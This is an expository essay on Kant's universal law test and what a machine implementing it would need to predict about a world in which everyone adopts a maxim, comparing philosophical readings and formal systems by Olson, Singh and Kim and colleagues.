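# Modeling the world in which everyone adopts a maxim

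## Kant's universal law test and why a machine needs a prediction to run it

The Formula of Universal Law is Immanuel Kant's first statement of the categorical imperative, set out in his 1785 book *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*. Kant (1724–1804) thought that every moral duty derives from this single principle, which binds all rational agents whatever they want. The formula permits an agent to act only on a maxim that the agent can "at the same time will" to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, and to will it as a universal law is, roughly, to will that everybody act on it too.

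Kant's universal law test resembles the familiar question "what if everybody did that?", but it is stricter. For Kant, lying is wrong because willing that everyone lie contradicts something in the liar's own plan, not because a world full of liars might be unpleasant. Much of the scholarly argument over the test concerns what kind of contradiction this is.

Computer scientists are interested in the formula because it does not label particular acts as right or wrong. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, contrasts it with the usual approach to machine ethics, in which designers write rules such as "do not harm" and then have to foresee the exceptions, such as a surgeon cutting into a willing patient. A machine that could run Kant's test would not need such a list, but it would have to predict how people would behave if everyone adopted the maxim, and the formula does not provide that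 prediction.

### The parts of a maxim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives a maxim the form "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is a type of act, C a type of circumstance and E the purpose. An example is "I will falsely promise to repay a loan when I am short of cash in order to get easy money." Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) implements the universal law test in a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, and stores each maxim as these three parts. Olson's system keeps only the act and the purpose, out of concern that people could tailor the circumstances to get the verdict they want.

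The purpose is harder to leave out of a maxim. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, reads the formula as a test of whether a reason is good enough to act on. If that is right, a maxim that omits the reason leaves nothing to test.

Kant followed the formula almost at once with a second wording, which tells us to act as if our maxim were to become, through our will, a law of nature. *Positive duties, maxim realism and the deliberative field* (2017) distinguishes a universal law, which perfectly rational agents would follow without exception, from a law of nature, a causal principle that agents follow because they cannot do otherwise. Kant seems to have thought that both wordings give the same verdicts. The law of nature version is easier to apply because it turns a question about willing into a question about what would happen in a world with that law.

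The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, describes the procedure in four steps. First, the agent states the maxim. Second, the agent universalizes it, recasting it as a law of nature by which everyone must act that way in those circumstances. The imagined world that results is the universalized world. Third, the agent asks whether acting on the maxim is conceivable in that world. Fourth, if it is, the agent asks whether he or she could rationally will to act on it there. If so, the maxim is permissible.

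### The test on a stolen watch

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021), a paper on giving AI systems ethical principles, describes a shopper who steals a wristwatch from an open display. His reasons are that he would like a new watch and that he can get away with taking one. If everyone with those reasons did the same, shops would install security measures, and he could not get away with it. One of his reasons would be false in that world, so his plan fails the universal law test.

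A computer can do much of this by rule. It can store the maxim, replace "I" with "everyone", and compare the result with the original plan. But the sentence about security measures is an empirical claim about shopkeepers, and the verdict depends on it. If shopkeepers would rather absorb the losses and leave the watches where they are, the shopper could still get away with the theft, and this particular contradiction would disappear. Kim and colleagues accept this, and treat the shops' reaction as a fact about the world, which a system might learn by asking shop owners what they would do if theft were widespread.

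### Three readings of "contradiction"

The prediction a machine has to make depends on what "contradiction" means, and Kant's wording does not settle that. Korsgaard sorts the interpretations into logical, teleological and practical ones. She finds support for all three in Kant's text and thinks he may never have noticed the differences.

On the logical reading, a maxim fails when the act it proposes could not exist in the universalized world. This reading works best for acts that depend on a practice, meaning a social arrangement, such as promising, that works only while people generally hold certain expectations. The argument is that if everyone in need of money made false promises to repay it, nobody would accept such promises, and they would soon cease to exist. The agent is then trying to imagine himself making a promise in a world without promises. A machine would have to predict the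 end of the practice, which Korsgaard concedes is hard to pin down. Practices survive some violation of their rules, since all of them are sometimes violated, and she says only that they cannot survive universal violation.

Hegel objected that a world without a given practice involves no contradiction. His example was the deposit, money left with someone for safekeeping. If everyone kept what others had entrusted to them, there would be no more deposits, but he saw nothing contradictory in that. Korsgaard replies, on behalf of the logical reading, that the contradiction is between the world without deposits and the agent's plan to use a deposit in it. So predicting that a practice would end is not enough to condemn the agent. A machine also has to compare that prediction with what the agent intends to do.

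The logical reading has trouble with killing. Korsgaard takes an example from Paul Dietrichson, who imagined a woman whose maxim is to kill any baby she bears that weighs less than six pounds. A baby's weight is no recognizable reason for killing it, so in Korsgaard's version the mother kills children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. The maxim is monstrous, but a world in which every mother acts on it is conceivable. Promising can die out through abuse because it exists only by convention, whereas killing depends only on the laws of nature and remains possible however often people do it. Korsgaard calls acts like promising conventional and acts like killing natural. The logical reading needs the prediction that the act could no longer take place, and for a natural act that prediction will always be false.

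On the simple version of the teleological reading, every instinct or type of action has a natural purpose, and a maxim fails if its universal adoption would make the instinct or action ill suited to that purpose. Kant argued against suicide in roughly this way: self-love exists to preserve life, so a law by which self-love led people to end their lives would set the instinct against its own function. The Kant scholar H. J. Paton preferred to speak of a systematic harmony of human purposes. On either version, the predictor needs a forecast of how the instinct or action would work under the new law and a prior claim about what it is for. A survey could not supply the claim about purpose. Korsgaard objects that the agent need not care about that purpose. A person set on suicide has no use for a well-functioning instinct of self-preservation and can will it away without inconsistency.

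Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve the agent's purpose once everyone used it for that purpose. Her main argument comes from Kant's account of ordinary means and ends. To will an end, rather than just wish for it, is to regard oneself as the cause that will bring it about, and causes work through means. Someone who wills an end but refuses the indispensable means, even though nothing prevents him from using them, is therefore in a kind of contradiction with himself. Similarly, someone who universalizes a false promise relies on the promise to get money while willing a world in which it can't get him money.

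The test requires predicting whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone did it, and the answer depends heavily on how one describes that purpose. In Korsgaard's account of theft, for example, the thief wants to have the thing when he wants it, with some guarantee of keeping it, and he would have no such guarantee if everybody simply took what they wanted. Korsgaard therefore predicts that the thief would lose what he stole, whereas Kim and colleagues predict that shops would stop the theft. These predictions concern different people's behavior, and one could be right and the other wrong.

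Taking purpose into account also lets some maxims pass that a cruder test would reject. The philosopher F. H. Bradley pointed out that if everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor left to help, which would make charity as self-destroying as theft. On the practical reading, charity still passes, because someone who gives to the poor wants them to have relief, and a world without poverty gives them that. A program that checked only whether the act could still take place would wrongly reject charity.

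The practical reading handles killing better than the logical one, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In an example Korsgaard admits is silly, the runner-up for a job considers murdering the successful candidate. If murder were the standard way to get a job, the murderer would be the next victim, and he has to be alive to hold the job. Korsgaard also argues that the jobs would go to murderers instead of the best candidates, so employers would change how they hire, perhaps by keeping candidates' names secret. Like the argument about shops, this one depends on a prediction of how an institution would protect itself. Korsgaard grants that neither argument covers someone who kills for revenge, who wants one death and no lasting benefit from it. Kleingeld (2018), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, doubts the first argument even for ordinary murders, because a killer's purpose may not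 always include secure possession of what he kills for.

Olson and Singh both build their systems on the practical reading, largely because of how it handles natural acts, but philosophers remain divided over it. Stapleford (2007) argues in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative* that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text. Kleingeld (2017) emphasizes Kant's phrase "at the same time" in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*. In a later reply to the Kant scholar Jens Timmermann, Kleingeld denies that the contradiction that decides a maxim's moral status lies in the imagined world. Even so, an agent would presumably have to work out what the universal law would bring about before knowing whether willing it clashes with anything.

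### Conception and will

The maxims discussed so far fail at the third step of the procedure, a failure Kant scholars call a contradiction in conception. Kant recognized that others pass that step but fail at the fourth, with a contradiction in the will. His clearest case is the maxim of never helping anyone. A world in which nobody helps anybody could exist, but Kant argued that a rational agent cannot will to live in it, because the agent has ends and will need help with some of them.

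On the practical reading, the two failures involve the same sort of contradiction but differ in which purpose is defeated. It is either the purpose written into the maxim or one that belongs to any rational will, such as being able to pursue one's ends effectively. The will test therefore needs a forecast too, and a broader one. To show that nobody can rationally will a world of undeveloped talents, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction has to assume that human happiness depends on other people having learned skills such as building pianos and harvesting food.

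The distinction matters because Kant linked contradictions in conception to perfect duties, which allow no exceptions for the sake of inclination, and contradictions in the will to imperfect duties, which leave some latitude. The duty to help others, for example, requires helping sometimes and to some extent. Killing therefore poses a second problem. Barbara Herman, another Kant scholar, considered the maxim of killing whenever that is necessary to get what one wants, and concluded that it fails only in the will. If she is right, the maxim seems to belong with that of never helping. Since Kant lets people decline to help on some occasions, he would then seem to let them kill on some occasions, which would be a problem for his theory. Kleingeld replies that this worry confuses two kinds of not helping, only one of which Kant permits, and that killing for convenience can be wrong every time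 even if its maxim fails only in the will. A designer who programmed "fails in the will" to mean "sometimes acceptable" would be making the mistake Kleingeld describes.

### What the formula leaves to experience

Kant insisted that the moral law owes nothing to observation of human beings, but he thought people need experience to apply it. He wrote in the preface to the *Groundwork* that moral laws "still require a power of judgment sharpened through experience", partly to tell in which cases they apply. His later derivations of particular duties go further and appear to rest on general facts about people, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a rival interpretation in which Kant was working from models that he assumed to be true of us.

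A human reader supplies such facts without noticing. Anyone who has been in a shop can guess what the owner would do about repeated thefts. A machine has to derive that guess from its world model, the facts and causal assumptions it uses to predict the universalized world. Olson states that the system needs no built-in moral intuitions, but that it reaches its verdicts only when it has enough non-moral background knowledge.

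Much of the knowledge needed to predict what would happen if everyone adopted a maxim is about how people respond to one another, which makes it harder to supply than a list of fixed facts. Kim and colleagues give the example of an ambulance driver, or an engineer programming a driverless ambulance, who plans to use the siren and lights whenever they would shorten the trip. If every ambulance did so on every trip, emergency or not, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, which would then save no time. Whether they would depends on what they expect a siren to mean, and the new policy would itself change that expectation.

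## Turning a maxim into a world where everyone acts on it

To predict how drivers would react to constant sirens, a machine first has to specify which ambulances use them, on which trips, and how long they have been doing so. "Everyone adopts the maxim" leaves all of this open. Two forecasters who agree about human behavior can still reach opposite verdicts if they start from different imagined worlds.

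### Who acts

Olson's example is Karli, who needs money to travel and is thinking of borrowing it from her friend Jan by falsely promising to repay it. The system stores her maxim as an act, Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), and a purpose, HasTravelMoney(karli). The universal law should not be that everybody makes false promises to Jan, so the system has to remove the names. It does this in three steps with a transformation that Olson writes as UL(M), the universal law of maxim M.

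1. It sorts the names into two groups. The first contains the agent and any name that appears in the purpose, which here means only Karli. The second contains any other names in the act, which here means only Jan.
2. It replaces each name with a variable, so that Karli becomes an agent x and Jan an agent y.
3. It puts "for every" before the variables from the first group and "there is some" before those from the second, and makes willing the purpose the condition for doing the act.

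The result is:

*For every agent x: if Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)), then there is some agent y such that Does(x, falsePromise(y)).*

In plain English, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody.

The choice between "every" and "some" affects how much lying the universalized world contains. As written, the law requires only one false promise per traveler, and all the travelers could make theirs to the same gullible friend. If Karli's purpose had been to have Jan's money, Jan's name would have been in the first group, and everyone would make a false promise to each person whose money they wanted. Likewise, in Olson's murder example, Karli plans to kill Jan to be hired over her, so both names appear in the purpose, and in the universalized world people murder every candidate they want to beat.

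The law leaves out Karli's need for money because that need is a circumstance. It therefore also covers people who want travel money but already have plenty in the bank. A world with this law contains more fraud than the world in Kant's example, where only people who believe they are in need make false promises. Promising might therefore survive in Kant's world even if it collapsed in this one.

Some circumstances return as part of the description of the act. Olson argues that the system would permit a surgeon to cut into a willing patient, because the surgeon's purpose is to save the patient's life. But the patient's willingness is a circumstance, not part of that purpose, so the system can take account of it only if somebody has included it in the description of the act. Kleingeld also points out that Kant's own examples of maxims often lack a purpose, such as the maxim to "endure no insult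 unavenged". UL(M) uses what people want to identify who acts, so it could not universalize that maxim as Kant states it.

In Singh's system, to will a maxim is to do the act whenever the circumstances hold, and a maxim is universalized when every person wills it. The circumstances determine who acts, and the goal matters only when the system checks whether the act still works. The act takes a person as its argument, so Sara's running is distinct from anyone else's, but the circumstances are a plain statement that is true or false of a whole world. Taken literally, universalizing "when I am strapped for cash, I will make a false promise" produces a world in which everyone makes false promises whenever the original agent is short of cash. Singh presumably means each person to respond to their own finances, but the formula does not specify whose finances they are.

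Kim and colleagues avoid this by attaching both the reasons and the act to each person. They require that the agent can rationally believe it possible for everyone to take the same reasons to justify the same act, while the agent's own reasons still apply and the agent still acts. The people who act are then those to whom the reasons apply in the imagined world, who may not be the same people as now. One of the watch thief's reasons was that he could get away with it. If every shop locks up its watches, that reason is false for everyone, and a world in which everybody shares the thief's plan may contain no thefts. The plan fails the test only because the condition requires the thief's own reasons to stay true.

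Applied to a false promise like Karli's, the three devices select different people:

| | Who acts | In the case of the false promise |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | Everyone who wills the purpose | Everyone who wants travel money |
| Singh | Everyone, when the circumstances hold | Everyone who is short of cash |
| Kim and colleagues | Everyone to whom the agent's reasons apply | Everyone who needs money and could get it by a false promise |

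Van Hees and Braham (2015) instead build the test from possible worlds and games, with separate variables for agents, maxims, intentions, actions and outcomes. Some philosophers universalize the permission to do an act rather than the act itself, which also raises the question of who would use that permission.

### How to describe the maxim

Singh gives an example of the tailoring that worried Olson, a man whose maxim is to lie for easy money when his name is John Doe. If everyone adopted that maxim, only the John Does would lie. There are few of them, other people would have little reason to become suspicious, and his lie would still bring in the money. The universalized world is almost the world we live in, so the maxim passes. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection. (On the strict reading of Singh's notation the maxim would fail, because everyone would lie as soon as the statement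 about his name was true, but that would be an accident.)

One reply is that a person's name is not morally relevant. This is surely right, but a machine would need a definition of moral relevance to apply it, and Singh leaves that to future work. The system's one formal check on wording requires that the circumstances not already contain the act or the goal. It rejects the maxim of eating breakfast, when one eats breakfast, in order to eat breakfast. Singh found that without this restriction, adding Kant's formula made the logic inconsistent. The check does not exclude John Doe's maxim, which is well formed.

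Removing circumstances, as Olson does, deals with the example as Singh states it, and UL(M) would also turn a proper name into a variable. But someone could still tailor a maxim through its purpose or its act. The purpose could include a predicate such as "is called John Doe", which the transformation would leave unchanged because it does not name anybody. Olson concedes that if Karli's murder of Jan were entered as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", which is true, the maxim might come out as permissible. Olson adds that choosing the right description probably still takes moral intuition and judgment, which the system was supposed to reduce the need for.

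Kim and colleagues have a better answer. They require the reasons in an action plan to be the most general set of conditions that the agent takes as justifying the act. The thief's plan refers to an item in a shop rather than a watch, because he would have taken anything he wanted and could get away with. By the same rule, John Doe's plan includes his name only if having a different name would make him give up lying.

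This rule excludes conditions that someone adds merely to pass the test, but not narrow conditions that are sincerely part of his reasons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a real thief might steal partly because the shop can easily bear the loss, no employee will be disciplined, and he will not feel guilty afterward. If he means all of that, it belongs in the plan, and each added condition reduces the number of thefts in the universalized world. The rule is even harder to apply to a machine, since what the machine "takes as justifying" an act may be whatever its designer specified.

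Rawls (2000), in *Lectures on the History of Moral Philosophy*, suggests that Kant assumed two limits on what the agent may know when asking whether we can will the imagined world. We are to ignore people's particular features and the specific content of their final ends, including our own, and to reason as if we did not know our place in that world. Rawls was thinking of an objection from Henry Sidgwick, who imagined a strong man calculating that he would gain more than he lost if nobody helped anybody. Under these limits, no one can know that he is strong. Nobles in a society of nobles and serfs also cannot adopt a maxim of helping only other nobles, because in Rawls's view it relies on "illicit information".

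John Doe's maxim looks illicit for the same reason, since a man who does not know his own name cannot use it. But being short of money is also a particular fact about a person, and Rawls keeps it in the false-promise maxim. So his restrictions still require a judgment about which particulars a maxim may mention.

A ban on all narrow descriptions would be a mistake anyway. In a well-known problem for Kant, a murderer comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. Critics say that the universal law test forbids lying to him, because if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing the answers and search the house. Singh follows Korsgaard's reply that the murderer is hiding his purpose, so the maxim is really one of lying to a liar. The murderer assumes that whoever answers the door does not know his purpose, so he has no reason to expect a lie, and the lie still works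 when everyone adopts the maxim. Korsgaard accepts that this does not apply to a murderer who announces his intentions. The redescription makes the maxim more specific and changes the verdict, just as John Doe's did. The difference is that the murderer's deception is a reason for lying to him, which a machine could not work out from any rule about grammar or generality.

### What stays the same

Once we have fixed the maxim and who acts on it, we still have to fill in the rest of the imagined world. Rawls adds the universalized maxim to the known laws of nature, as if it were a new one, and works out the equilibrium, the state into which things would settle. He calls the result the adjusted social world.

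Under the new psychological law, people *try* to make false promises when they need money, but other laws can stop them from succeeding. Rawls concludes that nobody in the adjusted social world can make such a promise. He reaches this conclusion by keeping ordinary facts about human beings, in particular that they learn from experience and remember the past. He does not mention keeping contract law, courts or the present habits of lenders. These are not laws of nature, so presumably they survive only if they are part of the new equilibrium.

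Olson holds much more of the actual world fixed, since only the universal law is supposed to differ between the two worlds. The system carries its list of facts about the actual world over into the world that the agent wills, which causes trouble if the new law would change one of those facts. Suppose the list includes the fact that some people are poor, together with a premise that universal charity would end poverty. Someone who willed universal charity would then seem to will both that there are poor people and that there are none, so the system would forbid charity. This is Bradley's old objection, and it arises here from the choice of what to hold fixed. To avoid it, a designer would have to leave out any fact that the maxim might alter, which requires predicting part of the universalized world.

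Kim and colleagues state their condition in terms of physical possibility, which holds too little fixed. It is physically possible for everyone to steal watches while shopkeepers do nothing about it, so the thief's plan could pass the condition as literally stated. The paper concludes that the plan fails, but this makes sense only if shopkeepers in the imagined world keep their actual dispositions. The proposal to ask shopkeepers what they would do implies this assumption.

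The theory of counterfactuals that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s falls between keeping everything and keeping only the laws of physics. A counterfactual is a statement about what would be the case if something were different, such as "if everyone made false promises, lending would stop". On their theory, this statement is true, roughly, if lending stops in the possible world most similar to ours in which everyone makes false promises. Stalnaker assumed a single nearest world, whereas Lewis allowed ties. Suppose that shops lock up their watches in some of the nearest worlds and put up with the losses in others that are equally near. For Lewis, it is then false that the thief would get away with it and also false that he would not. Stalnaker held that one or the other must be true, though it may be indeterminate which. A machine that used Lewis's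 theory would need a third answer, besides pass and fail, for such cases.

On Lewis's view, the nearest world matches our history exactly up to about the time of the change and violates the laws of nature as little as possible, while approximate resemblance afterward counts for little or nothing. Existing courts and habits therefore belong in the model as starting conditions, and the model is used to predict whether they last. If the nearest world instead kept as much of ours as it could, the nearest world of universal false promising would be one in which lenders somehow fail to notice, and no practice would ever collapse. Lewis was replying to this sort of objection, which Kit Fine raised against him in the 1970s. Fine pointed out that if Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a catastrophe, yet a world in which the wiring failed would look far more like ours.

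Those starting conditions could make a difference to Karli. Korsgaard expects that if nobody accepted promises to repay, people would either make no loans or find another way to ensure repayment. A society that already has courts and enforceable contracts may switch to those quickly. In a society without them, lending might stop.

Lewis's approach also makes it hard to ignore how everyone came to adopt the maxim. Millions of people taking up fraud overnight would be a very large departure from the laws of nature, so the nearest world might be one in which the change had an ordinary cause, such as a breakdown of the courts some years earlier. Lending might then have stopped because of the breakdown rather than the maxim. Rawls avoids this problem by simply adding the law. But he speaks of *the* equilibrium, as though there were always exactly one. If a market could settle into either trust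 with some losses or general suspicion, the outcome would probably depend on its starting habits, and Rawls doesn't say to keep those fixed.

### When the law begins

Suppose everyone adopts Karli's maxim at midnight. At breakfast Jan, who doesn't know this, lends her the money. The false promise still achieves its purpose, so on the practical reading the maxim passes. Rawls saw that an agent who willed the maxim as a law "from now on" might make a considerable fortune by deceit before other people caught on. He therefore imposes what he calls the perpetuity condition: we are to think of the adjusted social world as having reached its equilibrium long ago, and as if it had always existed and always will. In that world people laugh at false promises from the start, as they do in Kant's text.

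The perpetuity condition combines two different ideas, that the world has finished adjusting to the law and that the law has always held. In a world that has finished adjusting, promising once worked. Korsgaard describes such a history when she sets out the logical reading, saying that the practice would have died out "under stress of too many violations". If the law had always held, promising might never have begun, and it is unclear what Karli would be offering Jan or what people would be laughing at. For Karli's purposes the two worlds are equally bad, because she gets no money in either.

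The verdict on a maxim of killing can depend on when the universal law is supposed to have started. One example is a mother who kills crying children to get some sleep. On the practical reading, as Singh explains it, she cannot be secure in her own life, because her mother could have killed her as an infant. That threat exists only if the law was already in force when she was a baby. If it began this morning, it does not apply to her, because she is an adult, and she can sleep. Even if the law had always held, she survived it, so the argument has to be that she was once in danger, not that she is dead.

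The maxim of never helping anyone, which for Kant fails only in the will, has the opposite problem. If nobody had ever helped anybody, no infant would have survived, and there would be no adults to will the maxim. Kleingeld suggests that Kant was imagining a world of adults only. Rawls states the maxim with an exception for helping that serves one's own interests, which might cover parents, but he then describes a world in which no one, past, present or future, ever helps. Olson, by contrast, cites the care of infants to support the premise that every rational agent needs help to stay alive. A machine that applied the perpetuity condition literally, with human biology held fixed, would find that the maxim fails at an earlier stage than Kant said.

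The formulas don't represent any of this. Neither Olson's notation nor Singh's gives an act a date, so everyone's false promises, the loss of trust and the agent's own attempt all belong to the same timeless world. This has much the same effect as adopting Rawls's condition, but Olson and Singh don't have to defend it.

### Where the agent stands

Kant asks whether we could will the law for a system of nature that we were part of. Kleingeld does not look for the contradiction in the universalized world, though it seems natural to picture the agent living there and trying to act.

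On Kleingeld's reading, the formula requires that an agent deciding what to do be able to will to act on a maxim and simultaneously will that it become a universal law. A maxim fails if these two acts of will would contradict each other. In the case of the false promise, someone who tried to will both would will to act on the maxim and also will a world in which, as Kleingeld and most other interpreters predict, nobody could act on it. The contradiction is hypothetical, because real liars do not will that everyone lie and want other people to go on telling the truth.

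In his 2018 reply to Kleingeld, Timmermann agreed that "simultaneously" deserves attention, but argued that the agent has to be part of the imagined world and takes the maxim there to decide whether it can be willed. Kleingeld gave four answers in 2021. First, being part of an imagined world does not mean that the test takes place in it, since Kant addresses the formula to the actual person. Second, some of these worlds are inconceivable, so the agent cannot be placed in them. Third, in the conceivable ones the maxim is already a universal law, so it makes no sense to ask there whether it can *become* one. Fourth, the men in Kant's four examples reflect on their maxims in the actual world, not the imagined one.

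The second answer will not persuade everyone. Timmermann defends the practical reading, on which a world where no one believes a promise to repay is conceivable. A would-be swindler could live in it, but would go without the money. The third answer is stronger, and it also counts against Rawls's perpetuity condition, because a law that has always held cannot become a law either.

Mark Timmons, who defends a version of the logical reading, has objected that the second volition is superfluous, because a maxim that cannot even be conceived as a universal law has already failed. Kleingeld replies that a candidate who cannot start the engine in a driving test fails immediately, but fails the driving test, not a separate test of starting engines. This is a fair answer about what the formula requires, but Kleingeld also concedes by it that for such maxims the prediction about the universalized world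 is enough to reach a verdict.

In other cases, the agent's position changes what a machine has to predict. One example is the maxim of killing a few people without their consent whenever that would save a larger number. If everyone adopted it, surgeons would discreetly kill suitable passers-by for their organs, and more people would live. Kleingeld argues that the maxim passes on the practical reading because its purpose is achieved. It fails on Kleingeld's own reading, which the 2023 paper expanded to include what any finite rational being necessarily wills, the means to his or her present and possible future ends. Those means include staying alive, but under the universal law other people would kill the agent whenever the maxim's conditions were met.

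The practical reading therefore requires the machine to estimate how many lives the policy would save, while Kleingeld's requires it to determine whether the agent could be one of the victims. A critic might object that the policy also improves the agent's own chances of survival, since anyone is more likely to need an organ than to be killed for one. Kleingeld's emphasis on the missing consent suggests a reply, but it is not obvious that a contradiction between two volitions is enough to support that reply.

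This distinction does not cleanly separate the existing systems. Olson writes the test as two volitions by the same agent, Wills(a, UL(M)) and Wills(a, M), which looks like Kleingeld's reading, but then describes the second as willing to act on the maxim inside the universalized world. Kim and colleagues place the agent's reasons and act in the same possible world as everyone else's. In both systems, Karli is one of the borrowers in the universalized world, and whether her promise works depends on what lenders in that world have come to believe.

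## How universal false promising is supposed to end promising

Lenders in a world of universal false promising would supposedly believe nothing a borrower told them. Kant gives two versions of the argument for this in the *Groundwork*, each only a sentence or two long. In one, a man in difficulty wonders whether he may make a promise he does not intend to keep. Kant sets aside the prudent worry that the man might lose other people's trust by lying, and has him ask whether everyone in such difficulty could do the same. If they did, "there would properly be no promises". The man would be declaring his intentions to people who would not believe him or who, if they rashly did, would repay him "in the same coin".

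The other version concerns a borrower who knows that he cannot repay and that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay by a fixed time. Kant argues that if everyone who thought himself in need promised whatever he liked without meaning to keep it, people would laugh at all such utterances "as vain pretense". He concludes that both "the promise and the end one might have in making it" would be impossible. Defenders of the logical reading emphasize that the promise would be impossible, while defenders of the practical reading emphasize that the end would be.

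Only the passage about the man in a tight spot allows for people who would believe the promise anyway. Kant presumably means that these people share the maxim and will cheat the liar in turn. It is hard to derive a contradiction from that, because the liar already has his money by the time they cheat him, and Kant writes a few lines later that the maxim's fault does not lie in any disadvantage to the liar or anyone else. The argument therefore depends on nobody believing the promise.

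Kant was predicting how people would respond to widespread fraud. The prediction is less obvious than it looks, though he thought that someone could see this result without "well-informed shrewdness" or any experience of the world.

### The argument in six statements

Sesardić (2020), in *Kant Can’t Get No . . . Contradiction*, sets out what Kant would need to establish:

1. Whenever I am in need, I will make a false promise if that is in my interest.
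2. It is a universal law of nature that everyone accepts this maxim and acts on it.
3. There is no good reason to trust promises.
4. Everyone believes that there is no good reason to trust promises.
5. Nobody trusts promises any longer.
6. The practice of promising crumbles, and promising becomes impossible.

The argument starts from the maxim and its universalization, and each later statement is meant to follow from the one before it. Nothing in Kant's text matches the statement about what everyone believes. Sesardić adds it because people do not become suspicious of unreliable promises until they notice that the promises are unreliable.

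He also adds the words "if that is in my interest" to the maxim. Kant's borrower lies whenever he is in need, but real liars don't bother with people who are unlikely to lend, and they avoid cheating dangerous criminals who might take revenge. Rawls and several other commentators amend the maxim in a similar way.

Sesardić argues that Kant had no adequate justification for any of the four inferences, and that philosophers including Rawls, Korsgaard, O'Neill and Derek Parfit accepted some of them uncritically. There appears to be no published reply to his paper, so the best answers to it have to come from these philosophers' earlier work.

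### Whether every promise would be false

Someone who lies when it benefits him will also keep promises when that benefits him. Sesardić points out that few people would gain by cheating their friends, relatives, neighbors and colleagues, so a large share of ordinary promises might still be kept under the universal law. Even a swindler could have reason to repay a small loan with generous interest, to persuade the lender to advance a larger sum that he could then disappear with. Some versions of Kant's argument don't account for this. The philosopher Roger Scruton, for example, starts by assuming that everyone breaks their promises, which is a much stronger assumption than that everyone is willing to break them.

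Lenders would therefore still have some evidence about whether a borrower will repay. Sesardić compares a borrower who has a stable, attractive job that depends on a reputation for honesty with a stranger in a bar who makes the same promise. A lender who knew the universal law would trust the first but not the second. We should expect lenders in such a world to investigate borrowers more carefully rather than stop lending. He adds that if enough promises were honest, a lender might reasonably trust them all, even without being able to tell which ones were honest.

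One reply is that Kant meant a narrower class of promises. Korsgaard says that the promise, "or anyway a repayment-promise", would vanish, and Rawls applies the maxim only to people who need money and know that they cannot repay it. Under the universal law, all the promises that such people make are false. But the reply works only if lenders can recognize these borrowers, who have every reason to hide that they cannot repay.

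A better reply is that although honest and false promises would exist side by side, lenders who know that everyone lies when it benefits them would try to lend only to people who would not benefit from lying. The borrower with the good job, who was not planning to cheat, would get his loan, while the stranger in the bar, who was, would get nothing. Promising would survive in this world but false promising would mostly fail, which may be all that a defender of Kant needs to show.

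Sesardić would answer that lenders make mistakes, because they often know too little about a borrower's circumstances to tell whether he would gain by cheating. That is true, but the dispute is then about how often a liar could pass for someone with a reason to be honest. The small-loan trick is one way to do this, but it requires money for the first repayment, which Kant's borrower does not have.

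### Whether everyone would know

Even if promises were worthless, lenders would still have to find that out. Rawls held that they would, since people in his adjusted social world still learn from experience. The publicity assumption is that once everyone tries to make false promises, the law becomes public knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, knows that others know of it, and so on.

Sesardić objects that public knowledge is knowledge that anyone *can* have, and there is probably no law of nature that everyone actually knows. For example, some people pay mediums to communicate with the dead, though nobody can. Children take time to learn how dishonest adults are, and more children are always being born. Liars would also try to hide the truth by keeping an occasional promise, inventing excuses for the ones they broke and forging bank documents to show that they had paid. He points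 out that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy moves from what is "widely known" in one sentence to what "everyone knows" in the next. He also asks whether Korsgaard means many, most or all lenders when she writes in a 2018 book that they "would eventually get the idea".

Some philosophers assume that people in the imagined world know the maxim is universal. Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, considers a world in which the maxim is a universal law and, in a parenthesis, adds without argument that people know it is. This removes the gap, but the contradiction then comes from the universal law together with people's awareness of it, and one may ask why the test should include both.

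Whether publicity is part of the test seems to depend on which of Kant's wordings we use. Kant says that an acceptable maxim must fit into "a possible universal legislation". It would be strange to legislate for people who didn't know the law, so publicity is a natural part of the test on this wording. But a law of nature holds whether or not anybody knows about it. Rawls uses the law of nature version, which is presumably why he has to derive publicity from people's ability to learn, though people learn at different speeds.

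Lenders could also become suspicious without learning from past frauds, because they have adopted the maxim too. A lender who would lie if she were short of money can work out what a borrower intends by asking what she would do in his place. She can't discover the law of gravity this way, which makes Sesardić's comparison with other laws of nature less convincing. But she might still think that her friends are better people than she is, and a child who has never needed a loan has no such experience to draw on. So the argument supports only near-universal suspicion.

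Rawls adds that everyone knows that others know the law. Sesardić is right that this does not follow from everyone's knowing the law, but Rawls does not need it. A lender who distrusts a borrower will refuse him whether or not he knows she distrusts him. Whether borrowers know that lenders know the law affects how many bother to ask.

### The people who would still believe

A liar needs only one person with money to believe him, and Sesardić's best evidence that someone would is the advance-fee scam, in which victims pay money up front for a fortune that never arrives. A familiar version is an email promising millions of dollars to anyone who helps an African prince get at his bank account. It is common knowledge that these promises are never sincere, but they continue, and Sesardić cites an estimate that such scams cost their victims more than $12 billion in 2013. He takes this to refute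 Korsgaard's claim that too many violations would end promising.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that scam emails are crude on purpose, because a ridiculous story puts off everyone except the most gullible, so scammers don't waste time on people who would become suspicious later. According to Sesardić, false promisers could use the same strategy in a world where hardly anyone believed promises.

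Korsgaard's account of the false promise, on which "other people's honesty makes your deceit effective", suggests an answer. The victims of email scams live in a world where banks usually transfer money when they say they will, and where most people who promise a payment make it. If everyone adopted the scammer's maxim, these things would no longer be true, so the survival of scams in our world does not show that they would survive in that one.

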